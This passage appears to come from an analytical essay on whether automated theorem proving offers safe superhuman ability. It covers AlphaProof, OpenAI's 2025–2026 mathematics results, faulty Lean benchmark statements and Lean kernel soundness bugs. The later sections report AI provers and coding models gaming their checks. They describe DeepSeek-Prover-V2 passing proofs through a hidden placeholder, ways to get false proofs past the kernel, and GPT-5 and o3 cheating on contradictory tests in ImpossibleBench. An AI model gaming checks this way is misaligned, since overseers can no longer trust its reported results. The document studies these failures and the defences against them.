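| AlphaTensor | One multiplication at a time | Exact arithmetic | Up to 111 bits per move for 4×4 matrices | No |
| AlphaEvolve | The text of a program | An evaluator that people write | No fixed size | None reported, but it exploited flawed scores |
| Thompson's circuit | 1,800 bits of chip settings | A voltage measured on the chip | 1,800 bits | Yes, physical quirks of one chip |
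| Bird and Layzell's circuits | About 1,500 switches | A measured signal | Up to about 1,500 bits | Yes, radio waves from nearby computers |

The amount of search alone does not explain why Thompson's circuits made use of the outside world. His algorithm tested about 250,000 designs, while AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself and examined hundreds of continuations before every move. AlphaZero went from random moves to superhuman play without becoming able to affect anything new. The circuits came into contact with their surroundings because a physical instrument supplied their scores.

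These systems provide less evidence about whether a powerful AI would stay within its task if it had other options. In Go, AlphaZero could choose only among 362 moves, so it was certain to stay on the board whether or not strong search tends to make systems seize resources. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely would therefore have no reason to change their mind, however many games they watched.

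AlphaEvolve provides a little more evidence, because its programs could in principle do other things. Suppose the chance that researchers would report no outside action in a project of this kind is 70% under the first hypothesis and 99% under the second. Hearing of none would then lower the probability of the first hypothesis from 50% to about 41%. The true numbers are unknown, and tight confinement of the programs would push both toward 100%, making the observation even weaker evidence.

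Yudkowsky worries about optimization power that carries over from one target to another, and AlphaZero's doesn't carry over even from shogi to Go. AlphaEvolve comes closer to the systems he has in mind, since the same language models can work on sphere arrangements, encryption code and matrix multiplication. But each run still optimizes for one score that people wrote, and the models only propose changes to a program. People also choose the problem and decide what to do with the answer.

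A more informative experiment would keep AlphaEvolve's search the same but let the evolved programs extend their own time limit. In search mode, a program that ran for longer than its 100 seconds would often find a better construction and earn a higher score. Researchers could see whether the search found this option and kept using it. A program that extended its limit would be acquiring a resource to do better at pure mathematics, even though every construction it submitted still passed an exact check.

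## Automated theorem proving as a safe route to superhuman ability

A prover that could only submit proofs would have no way to extend its own time limit, even if more time would help. Mathematics also has no obvious limit on skill, so such a prover might become far better than any mathematician while remaining as confined as a Go program. This makes theorem proving attractive to people who worry about strong optimizers, as a way to get superhuman ability without much danger.

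### The case for safety

One reason to think automated theorem proving is a safe route to superhuman ability is that its specification is exact. A Lean statement determines what counts as a proof, so a stronger search can't over-optimize it the way it can a reward model. This assumes that the formal statement expresses what people meant, which is not always true.

Checking also takes little compute. A search may run for days on thousands of processors, but the kernel only has to go through the finished proof. People supervising a superhuman system in formal mathematics can leave the checking to the kernel, whereas in most other fields they would have to judge work that they couldn't follow.

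People can also discard the proof, as in the LessWrong example of a sealed verifier that returns only 1 or 0. With that design, 1,000 theorems produce at most 1,000 bits of output, equivalent to 125 typed characters. The prover has even less freedom than that, because a sound kernel never returns 1 for a statement without a valid proof. The prover can influence the output only by withholding a proof it could have given.

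Finally, proving theorems requires no knowledge of people. A system has to know that processors are for rent before it can rent them, and what a supervisor believes before it can mislead them. Axioms, definitions and earlier theorems contain no such information. AlphaZero learned Go from the rules alone, and a prover might learn mathematics in a similar way.

None of these features determines what the prover aims at. The argument is that even a prover with a bad aim would do little harm if it knew nothing about the world and couldn't act on it. The argument therefore depends on whether engineers can build a very strong prover without teaching it about the world.

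### How AlphaProof learns and searches

Google DeepMind's prover AlphaProof shows how much of this is possible in practice. Its neural network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. Hubert and colleagues first trained it to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of code and mathematical writing. They then trained it on about 300,000 steps from human-written proofs in Mathlib, a large shared library of mathematics in Lean.

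The next stage follows AlphaZero, except that it needs a supply of theorems to prove. AlphaZero could generate its own training games because every game of Go starts from the same empty board. Each proof starts from a particular theorem, and people have written far fewer theorems in Lean than in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues therefore adapted Gemini, Google's general-purpose language model, to translate problems into Lean. It translated each problem in many ways, turning about 1 million problems into about 80 million formal statements.

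Experts had translated about 2,500 problems by hand to start this process. To improve the translator, Hubert and colleagues had it translate problems for which they already had a correct Lean version. They then ran AlphaProof briefly to try to prove the two versions equivalent, and the translations it proved equivalent became new training examples. On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for high-school students, the translator was right 60% of the time with one attempt per problem.

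Wrong translations are still useful for training. Suppose a problem asks for a proof that n² + n is even for every whole number n, and the translation leaves out the second term. The translated statement, that n² is always even, is false, but AlphaProof can disprove it with n = 1 and learn from the disproof.

A training attempt has five steps:

1. A program called the matchmaker chooses a statement and tells AlphaProof, at random, to prove or disprove it.
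2. The network receives the current state of the proof, suggests several tactics, and estimates how many more steps the proof will need.
3. Lean runs each tactic. The search discards tactics that fail and merges those that lead to the same state.
4. The search chooses which state to examine next, using nearly the same rule as AlphaZero.
5. The attempt ends when Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, or when the computing budget runs out. Successful attempts become training data, and failed ones don't.

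AlphaZero's rule needs a value for each move, so AlphaProof converts its estimate of the remaining steps into one:

value = γ^(remaining steps − 1)

Here γ is a constant below 1. If γ were 0.9, a goal one step from completion would have a value of 1, and a goal 11 steps away about 0.35.

When a tactic splits a goal into several smaller ones that all need proofs, only the longest branch counts toward the score. A split into two goals of 5 steps each scores −5, while a split into goals of 2 and 8 steps scores −8, although both proofs contain 10 steps. This rewards the prover for dividing a problem evenly. The search also concentrates on the remaining goal that looks hardest, because one unproved goal makes the whole attempt fail.

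Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaProof never has to commit to a step. It keeps the whole tree of partial proofs and can return to any of them until it finds a proof or runs out of budget. In Demski's terms, it is a selector throughout, and its mistakes waste only computing time.

Each finished proof then goes through a separate check with the ordinary version of Lean, and an added command confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) found that some of another prover's accepted proofs depended on Lean's placeholder for missing steps.

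AlphaProof also trains while it works on the hardest problems. Gemini and other programs write hundreds of thousands of variants of the target theorem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible intermediate steps. AlphaProof then runs its usual training on these variants and the target, which specializes it to that problem.

### Results and cost

AlphaProof's best-known test was the 2024 Olympiad. Experts translated five of the six problems into Lean, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, handled the geometry problem. Four of the five asked for an answer as well as a proof, so Gemini proposed 500 candidate answers for each of those four. AlphaProof quickly disproved 99% of the wrong candidates for one problem and 98% for another, but only 7% for the hardest.

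It then proved three of the five, including the hardest, which only five human contestants had solved. Each proof took two to three days, whereas contestants have nine hours for all six problems. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems. Together, the two systems scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

The table gives the share of three sets of formal problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing per problem. A TPU is a Google chip for running neural networks.

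| Computing per problem | High-school competitions (miniF2F) | Past Olympiads | Undergraduate Putnam competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, with training on variants | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, with training on variants | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Before the 2024 Olympiad, the best published score on miniF2F was 43.4%. On the Putnam problems, the best system that Hubert and colleagues compare with AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover-V2, solved 5.3%. The largest compute budget they report for AlphaProof is 360,000 times the smallest, but it raised the score on past Olympiads by only 25 percentage points. Even with the largest budget, AlphaProof solved just 20.3% of the combinatorics problems.

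Training also required a lot of compute. Learning from the Mathlib proofs took about 10 TPU-days, the main reinforcement learning about 80,000, and translating the problems into exact specifications about 100,000. Producing enough specifications therefore took more compute than learning to satisfy them.

AlphaProof has an exact specification and its proofs take little compute to check, but it is less clear that the system lacks knowledge of people. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that the text used in its early training came from a broad collection of web pages. Gemini, which was trained on a great deal of human writing, also translated the problems, guessed the answers and wrote the variants. The prover only receives Lean states and returns tactics, so Gemini's knowledge reaches it only as formal statements. Still, the complete system depended on a general model at every stage that involved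 choosing what to prove.

### What other provers learn from an exact check

Most open provers are simpler than AlphaProof. Many write a whole proof at once, submit it to Lean and try again if it fails. Figures collected in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* show that this can compete with step-by-step search. The best whole-proof model in its comparison solved 59.2% of the miniF2F problems with 64 attempts at each, while a tree search that examined 3,200 states per problem solved 55.0%. The tree search solved more of a set of undergraduate textbook problems, 21.5% compared with 19.1%. The underlying models differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of the search.

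Vamshi and Yang made a cleaner comparison by keeping the model fixed. Their program searches over plans written in ordinary language, and the only feedback from Lean is how many of the resulting proofs pass. With 32 attempts per problem, it solved 26 of 659 Putnam problems, compared with 18 when the model wrote 32 proofs without searching over plans.

Rewarding a model with an exact check does not necessarily extend what it can prove. If a model proves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 512 attempts have a 63% chance of producing a proof. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) applied a standard training method to a DeepSeek prover, using Lean to check its proofs. The trained model did much better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem but worse with hundreds, because training had mainly reinforced correct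 proofs that were already common.

They responded by reducing the reward by up to about 25% for the correct proofs the model was most likely to generate. In one pass through 9,600 training problems, the original model solved 7,707, the standard method 7,860, and the best version of the new method 8,065. The same check ensured in every case that rewarded proofs were valid, but new ideas had to come from the model's existing range or from a longer search.

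This may be one reason broad language models have advanced so quickly in mathematics, since they start with a much wider range of ideas than a network trained only on formal proofs. However, the results of He and colleagues come from a fairly small model and a single training method, and AlphaProof trains on variants to try to get past the same limit.

### General models that write proofs

In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems from that year's Olympiad, scoring 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked within the contestants' time limits, without internet access or other tools, and wrote its proofs in prose. Former medalists graded the proofs. OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek said the model had received "very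 little IMO-specific work."

No program can check a prose proof exactly. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that a month before OpenAI's result, Terence Tao had suggested this would make training difficult because "you can't hire enough humans to grade those." OpenAI has not disclosed how it solved the problem, so nobody outside the company knows how exact its training signal was.

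Tworek also said that the same reinforcement learning system had helped to train ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer, and a model that came second in a programming contest after writing code for almost ten hours. The approach that won gold lacked most of the features that the case for safety relies on, because people had to read the proofs and the training system also produced models that act in the world.

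### Mathematics in late 2026

By the autumn of 2026, general models had moved on to open problems. In September, OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. On October 6, it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, all from an unreleased model. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems after its systems had saturated its existing mathematics benchmarks. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

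If each group answers one problem, the model produced something worth publishing for roughly 9% of the problems. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the most striking claims. They include proofs of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis and of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

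About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, and readers had only the prose for the rest. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised 14 others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave the 42% figure at the end of November. It quotes Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, who expects most of the work to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve, because nobody can tell how reliable the model is without them.

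Several mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions and suggested that the model had generated them. OpenAI did not answer when asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model produced some of the problems as well as the proofs, so the specification no longer came entirely from people.

Experts still have work to do even when there is a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the argument in the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Two mathematicians who were working on the problem also allege that OpenAI used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

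On October 26, OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a certain kind of logical formula. The hypothesis is that the time any algorithm needs on the hardest formulas grows exponentially with the number of variables. An algorithm whose time grew like 2^√n would refute it, because quadrupling the number of variables from 100 to 400 would only double the exponent, from 10 to 20. Many results in computer science assume the hypothesis.

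OpenAI says that its model found the proof on October 16 and that Lean verified it the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains that the Lean version establishes a slightly slower algorithm than the paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are leading an outside review with Ryan Williams of MIT. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that the three warned against treating their participation as certification. Anthropic also announced a disproof. On November 7, *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) still described the experts' verdict as pending.

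OpenAI also claimed a proof related to another prize problem, the Yang–Mills problem in mathematical physics. It has withheld the 1,147-page text while five physicists decide what to do with it. At 3,000 characters a page, that is about 3.4 million characters, so anyone who reads the proof receives far more information from the system than the single bit that a sealed checker would release.

The table compares three of these systems.

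| | AlphaProof, 2024 | OpenAI's Olympiad model, 2025 | OpenAI's unreleased model, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it writes | Lean tactics | Proofs in prose | Papers in prose, with Lean versions of about 42% of the main results |
| What checks the result | Lean | Former medalists | Lean for those versions, mathematicians for the rest |
| Hardest problems | Olympiad problems | Olympiad problems | Open research problems |
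| Time or computing | Two to three days per Olympiad problem solved | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result |
| Related abilities | None reported | The same training system helped to produce a computer-using agent | Navier–Stokes involved a large group of agents |

The strongest results in 2025 and 2026 came from general models. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that a single agent produced nearly all of the October manuscripts from a single prompt. OpenAI may have trained that model partly on results from the Lean proof checker, but it has not said so. Hubert and colleagues expected research mathematics to be a difficult next step for AlphaProof because it requires new concepts as well as proofs from an existing library.

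### The exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether this kind of ability could come without danger. Ngo distinguished solving intellectual problems from achieving outcomes in the world. He suggested that a system trained mainly to predict things would lack much of the machinery people use to pursue goals. His example was an AI trained to prove theorems, perhaps with one part setting problems for another to solve. He expected that it could far surpass humans at this without having goals about the real world.

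Yudkowsky replied that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its designers call the task. He also argued that Ngo was underestimating how much different abilities have in common. He said it is hard to build a system that drives red cars well but could not easily learn to drive blue ones. He claimed that people prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they once applied to stone tools and to other people, and that someone who understood that reasoning would find it more plausible that skill at proving theorems would generalize to making tools and manipulating people.

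Ngo offered GPT-3, an early large language model, as some evidence for his view, because it could do various reasoning tasks without acting much like an agent. Yudkowsky answered that GPT-3 relied on a vast number of memorized shallow patterns. He suspected that just making such models larger would not produce a true general intelligence.

Ngo also pointed out that evolution had shaped human brains far more for competing with other people than for doing science. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one as good at taking over the world. Yudkowsky broadly agreed, but said Ngo would overestimate how far an AI's scientific ability could go without the ability to take over the world. He thought an AI trained only on subjects like mathematics would probably be safe at the level of a not very bright person, but he was more worried about one at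 Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, a hypothetical case in which a machine-readable proof of a single theorem slightly beyond human reach would save the world. His example was the abc conjecture, a statement about sums of whole numbers whose claimed proof most experts do not accept. He thought engineers might build a shallow mind that found the proof through wide memory and deep search, without understanding mathematics as deeply as people do. He was not sure this would work, but his view of intelligence did not rule it out.

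### Testing both views against the record

Neither AlphaProof nor OpenAI's 2026 model is an example of what Ngo predicted. AlphaProof is the closest match to his example, since one system writes the problems, another tries to solve them, and Lean checks the proofs. But it is not far beyond human level. It took days to solve problems that the best contestants solve in hours, and it failed to solve most of the combinatorics problems. OpenAI's 2026 model may be beyond human level on some open problems, but it was not trained only to prove theorems.

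Yudkowsky's view would explain this gap if proving at the highest level needs the broad reasoning that general training provides. A simpler explanation is that companies earn far more from general models, so they spend far more on them. AlphaProof's reinforcement learning and translation together took about 180,000 TPU-days, and no developer is publicly known to have given a specialized prover the resources that now go into a leading general model. Until someone does, the results fit both explanations.

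The training shared by OpenAI's Olympiad model and its computer-using agent is weaker evidence for Yudkowsky's comparison with cars than it first appears. OpenAI started with models that had already learned from a huge range of human writing, then trained them for many purposes. Their success shows that one method can teach both skills, but not that learning to prove theorems also teaches a system to handle people or tools.

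A direct test would take AlphaProof's network from before and after its main reinforcement learning and train both versions on the same number of examples from an unrelated planning task. If proving theorems uses the same reasoning as planning, the later version should learn the task faster. Hubert and colleagues report no such test, and their paper doesn't show whether AlphaProof can do anything except prove theorems.

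AlphaProof also resembles the shallow mind that Yudkowsky described, because it relies on 80 million practice problems, deep search and training on hundreds of thousands of variants. The findings of He and colleagues fit his picture too, since the training they studied mostly strengthened proofs the model could already find. But the problems in the Nature paper come from competitions, so people had already solved them, and they don't show whether such a prover could go even slightly beyond what people can prove.

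If most of the October manuscripts are correct, they go much further than Yudkowsky's exception. They would prove hundreds of theorems that people had not proved, with a few hours of computing each. We can't tell from a correct proof whether the model found it through shallow patterns and a great deal of search, or through the deeper reasoning that worried him.

We can learn even less from correct proofs about a prover's goals, Ngo's main concern, because a confined prover behaves the same way whatever its goal is. A general model that also works as an agent does pursue results in the world, but its developers trained it to do so, and its behavior therefore can't show what training on theorems alone would have produced.

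Ngo said he would have been less optimistic if language models could learn to reason only by first acting in complicated environments. The DeepSeek-R1 experiment suggests that they don't need to, since rewarding correct final answers greatly improved a model's reasoning. That result favors Ngo, but OpenAI did not keep training on checkable answers apart from training to act. It announced its Olympiad result and ChatGPT Agent in the same week.

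## Wrong specifications and accepted non-solutions

Training on checkable answers works only as well as the check does. A proof assistant's kernel is almost perfectly accurate at checking whether a proof establishes a given formal statement. But people usually want to know whether a system has solved the problem they had in mind, and the kernel can't check that. Many researchers still treat proof assistants as exempt from this concern. *FormalRewardBench* (Ulusan, Akbudak et al., 2026), for example, describes their rewards as "perfectly accurate", in contrast to learned reward models, which a system can hack.

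### From an idea to a score

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, divide the life of a benchmark problem into five stages. One of their examples goes through them like this:

1. **The informal problem.** A quantity P changes over six days, and on day t it equals t² − 12t + 180. On which day is P equal to 160? The answer is day 2, because 4 − 24 + 180 = 160.
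2. **The formal statement.** A person or a language model translates the problem into Lean. The translation makes t a natural number and claims that, for t from 1 to 6, P equals 160 exactly when t equals 2.
3. **The proof.** A prover receives the Lean statement and tries to prove it.
4. **The kernel.** Lean's kernel accepts or rejects the proof.
5. **The score.** An evaluation program counts the accepted proofs and reports a success rate.

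The translation in stage 2 is wrong. Natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, and 4 − 24 comes out as 0. P is then 180 on day 2, and on the other five days as well. The Lean statement is false, so no prover can prove it, and the stage 5 score drops because of a mistake the prover didn't make.

The same convention can also make false claims provable. With this translation, a prover could show that P stays at 180 for all six days, although its real value falls from 169 to 144. The kernel would correctly accept that proof, because the claim is true of the Lean formula and the kernel checks only that the proof establishes the formal statement.

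Other translations lose part of the problem. In a 1981 Olympiad problem, the task is to find f(4, 1981) for a given function f. One Lean version requires only a rule that gives each value of f(4, y) from the previous one, which is a step toward the answer. In a 1991 problem, the task is to prove that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. The first Lean version didn't require the points to be different, so the statement is false when all 997 are in the same spot.

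The worst case is a statement whose assumptions contradict each other, since anything follows from a contradiction. One problem in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems, is about an endless repeating string of letters whose shortest period is N. The Lean translation expressed "shortest" by saying that no number below N is a period. But zero is below N, and Lean counts it as a period because shifting a string by zero places leaves it unchanged. A prover could derive a contradiction in a few lines and "prove" the Olympiad problem without using anything about strings. CombiBench's maintainers have since corrected the statement.

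### An audit of five benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues looked for such faults in five widely used Lean benchmarks. The benchmarks have many copies, corrections and partial releases, so the audit covered 13 versions with 10,318 problems in total.

They wrote programs that search each statement for known hazards. When a statement subtracts b from a in natural numbers, for example, the program tries to prove from the other assumptions that b is no larger than a, and reports a finding if it fails. Other programs look for division by a number that might be zero, since Lean evaluates division by zero as zero, and for square roots or logarithms of numbers outside the usual range.

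Some findings come with a certificate that a machine can check. A program may find specific numbers that refute the statement, or prove that the statement's assumptions contradict each other. The program also flags any claim that the benchmark file declares as an axiom, because a prover can cite an axiom instead of proving the claim.

| Benchmark | Versions audited | Problems, all versions | Findings | Certified findings |
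|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath | 2 | 5,985 | 3,463 | 147 |
| miniF2F | 7 | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| ProofNet | 2 | 742 | 149 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 1 | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| CombiBench | 1 | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

Ammanamanchi and colleagues warn that these counts are not error rates for the benchmarks, because they did not remove duplicates. Two of the miniF2F versions contain the same statements in different groups, so their 74 findings appear twice. One problem can also trigger several findings, so ProverBench has more findings than problems. Exactly half of the certified findings are axioms in ProverBench.

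The other 4,435 findings are warnings, and some are false alarms. When Ammanamanchi and colleagues labeled 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 pointed to a real fault. The audit therefore shows that faults are common, especially in large collections, but it doesn't measure what share of the problems are faulty.

They corrected the statements of 20 problems with certified faults and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the faulty versions, which were unprovable. After correction, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B solved three and Kimina-Prover-8B solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead. Provers did worse on a corrected version of ProofNet than on the original, whose translations had made some problems easier. Both kinds of fault can occur in one benchmark and their effects can partly cancel, so a plausible overall score doesn't show that the problems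 are sound.

### Accepted proofs with a hole in them

A checker can accept an invalid proof even when the theorem is stated correctly. Lean has a placeholder called sorry, which lets a user leave a step unproved, and it normally warns about any theorem that uses it. Before version 4.20.0, a proof could avoid this warning. The tactic apply?, which searches the library for theorems that might finish the current step, could insert a hidden placeholder without reporting an error. If the same proof contained a certain kind of type mismatch, Lean stopped processing the theorem before it issued the warning. The output then showed no errors, although Lean's kernel had never checked the theorem.

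DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a prover trained with reinforcement learning, produced such proofs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues count at least three among the solutions its developers claimed, one on miniF2F and two on PutnamBench, a collection of problems from the Putnam competition. One of the Putnam problems concerns a square grid with n rows, filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows are orthogonal. The task is to show that if the grid contains an a-by-b block of 1s, then a × b is at most n. The model's proof converted a × b and n into another kind of number, used apply? for the claim that a × b is at most n, and converted back, so the hidden placeholder replaced the proof of the entire problem.

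There were false proofs beyond these three cases. Vamshi and Yang ran the 7-billion-parameter version of the model on 659 Putnam problems. They then added to every accepted proof a command that lists the axioms the proof depends on, which exposes a hidden placeholder.

| Method | Attempts per problem | Problems with an accepted proof | Removed by the axiom check | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
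| Whole proofs | 32 | 13 | 4 | 9 |
| Whole proofs | 128 | 18 | 8 | 10 |
| Tree search over plans | 32 | 27 | 11 | 16 |
| Tree search over plans | 128 | 44 | 19 | 25 |

Quadrupling whole-proof attempts added one genuine solution and four false ones. This is expected from the formula p ÷ (p + e) on problems where genuine proofs are rare. On the easier miniF2F problems, where the model succeeds about three-quarters of the time, the check removed nothing.

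The tree search produced more false solutions than whole-proof sampling, but also more genuine ones. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the search only made more use of a trick the model already had. The same check found no hidden placeholders in the proofs of two other provers, so training on Lean's verdicts doesn't inevitably produce the trick. Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that provers trained with reinforcement learning will find and exploit any loophole that raises their reward, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

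A second way around the kernel is a tactic called native_decide. Some statements reduce to a long calculation, such as checking that none of a million cases breaks a rule. The kernel can do the calculation itself, but slowly. With native_decide, Lean compiles the calculation into a fast program, runs it, and adds the result to the proof as an axiom. The proof then depends on Lean's compiler and on any faster code that libraries substitute for definitions, as well as on the kernel. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report that bugs in these parts have led to proofs of False, Lean's name for a statement that is never true. Any statement can be proved from False.

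According to The Lean Language Reference, honest uses of native_decide are usually fine. But a prover that is free to use it can search for any calculation on which the compiled code and the kernel disagree. Evaluators can prevent this by forbidding native_decide.

### Faults in the kernel itself

The hidden placeholder worked because the proof never reached the kernel. In the summer of 2026, people also found several faults in the kernel.

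Release notes from Lean (2026) describe the first bug, which was fixed on July 22. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It let a malicious program make the kernel accept a proof of False, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program already had cruder ways to get a bad proof accepted.

The second was more serious. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture, which is still unsettled, says that if you start with any positive whole number and keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The disproof exploited a gap in the kernel and contained no placeholder. According to the developers' account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof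 of False on July 28, and the developers pushed a fix an hour after his report.

The gap concerned types defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. A type can have a parameter that its definition never uses, and the kernel did not properly check what a proof supplied for such a parameter. Kumar's proof used this to get past the type checker, the part of the kernel that verifies each step is legal. Lean (2026) reports that the exploit worked even against the strictest recommended way of validating a proof.

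The August release notes from Lean (2026) list a dozen changes to the kernel, including fixes for several more faults that could let a false proof through. One of these faults also affected the strictest validation method. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a tiny, nonsensical proof of the theorem with Lean's blue check marks beside it. The security company found the flaw behind this proof while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The flaw was in a function that cuts pieces out of text, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

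Lean's logic may be sound, but the kernel is a program that implements that logic, and for some time it had faults that let it accept proofs of False. People found all of these faults while looking for bugs with the help of AI tools. The sources report no prover that found a kernel fault by itself during training or ordinary use. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 exploited a fault in the software around the kernel, using an ordinary tactic that also appears in many valid proofs.

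### Listing axioms, second kernels and comparator

The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or try to mislead. It groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones. Regardless of an AI system's intentions, a search that keeps whatever the checker accepts can find the same gap an attacker would.

The check marks in the editor are enough for honest everyday work, and the Lean manual recommends stricter checks beyond that. The first, which Vamshi and Yang used, lists the axioms a theorem depends on. An unfinished step or a use of `native_decide` shows up as an extra axiom beyond the three standard ones. The second replays the stored proofs through the kernel, which catches theorems that a program added without a kernel check.

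The strictest tool is comparator, which the Lean developers built for a series of mathematics competitions for AI systems. The user writes the theorem in a trusted "challenge" file and leaves out the proof. The solver supplies a "solution" file containing the same theorem with a proof. Lean's *Comparator* documents what happens next:

1. Comparator compiles each file in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps any code in the file away from the rest of the computer.
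2. It exports the results as plain data.
3. It checks that every definition used in the theorem is the same in both files. Otherwise a solver could redefine "prime" and prove something easier.
4. It rejects any proof that uses an axiom outside a permitted list.
5. It replays the proof through the kernel and, if the user asks for it, through a second kernel called nanoda.

The sandbox is needed because compiling a Lean file runs its tactics, which are programs. For the same reason, the documentation assumes the user has never compiled the solver's file outside comparator. Otherwise, code in the file could have altered the challenge, and comparator would then confirm the wrong theorem.

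Nanoda, one of a growing number of independent kernels, did not have the fault behind the false Collatz disproof. A June presentation from Lean (2026) lists Nanoda, which is written in Rust, alongside the official C++ kernel and another written in Lean. Anyone can submit a kernel to a public site that hosts them, and disagreements between kernels reveal bugs that neither would reveal alone.

Kumar still got past nanoda, which had an unrelated, recently fixed bug, and showed that one proof could exploit both kernels at once. The extra safety of a second checker depends on the two rarely failing on the same proof, but an attacker who knows a bug in each can exploit both in one proof. A prover rewarded only when both kernels accept would also have a reason to do this, although finding two bugs is much harder than finding one.

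A proof about a program has similar limits. kirancodes.me's *Who Watches the Watchers* (2026) reports faults in a Lean ZIP program that had been proved correct. A 156-byte ZIP file could make the program write far outside its reserved memory. That fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses, and it affected all versions of Lean 4 at the time. A second fault, which could crash the program, was in the program's own code for reading archives, which passed on a size stated in the file without checking it.

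### Tests as a weaker check

Most programs have no formal specification. A person describes in ordinary language what the program should do, and tests check it on particular inputs. A program can pass by storing the expected answers, and a model that can edit the files may also be able to change the tests.

ImpossibleBench (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often models take such shortcuts. It takes tasks from two coding benchmarks and alters the tests to contradict the written instructions. In "one-off" tasks, one test expects a slightly wrong answer, and in "conflicting" tasks, two tests expect different answers for the same input. No program can follow the instructions and pass, so a model's pass rate measures how often it cheats.

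On the one-off tasks made from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the time. On the conflicting tasks, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. When the models could stop and report that a task was faulty, their pass rates on the conflicting tasks fell to 9% and 12%. The models had therefore often cheated when they could not succeed honestly and had no way to report the fault. The test does not show how often they cheat on tasks they could solve properly, since a cheat and an honest solution would both pass.

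Faulty tests also reject good work. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs, and examined the 138 problems that models often failed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if the other 362 have no such faults. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, and it concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

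When cheating is common, a model's score depends on how evaluators count the cheating. METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, estimates models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

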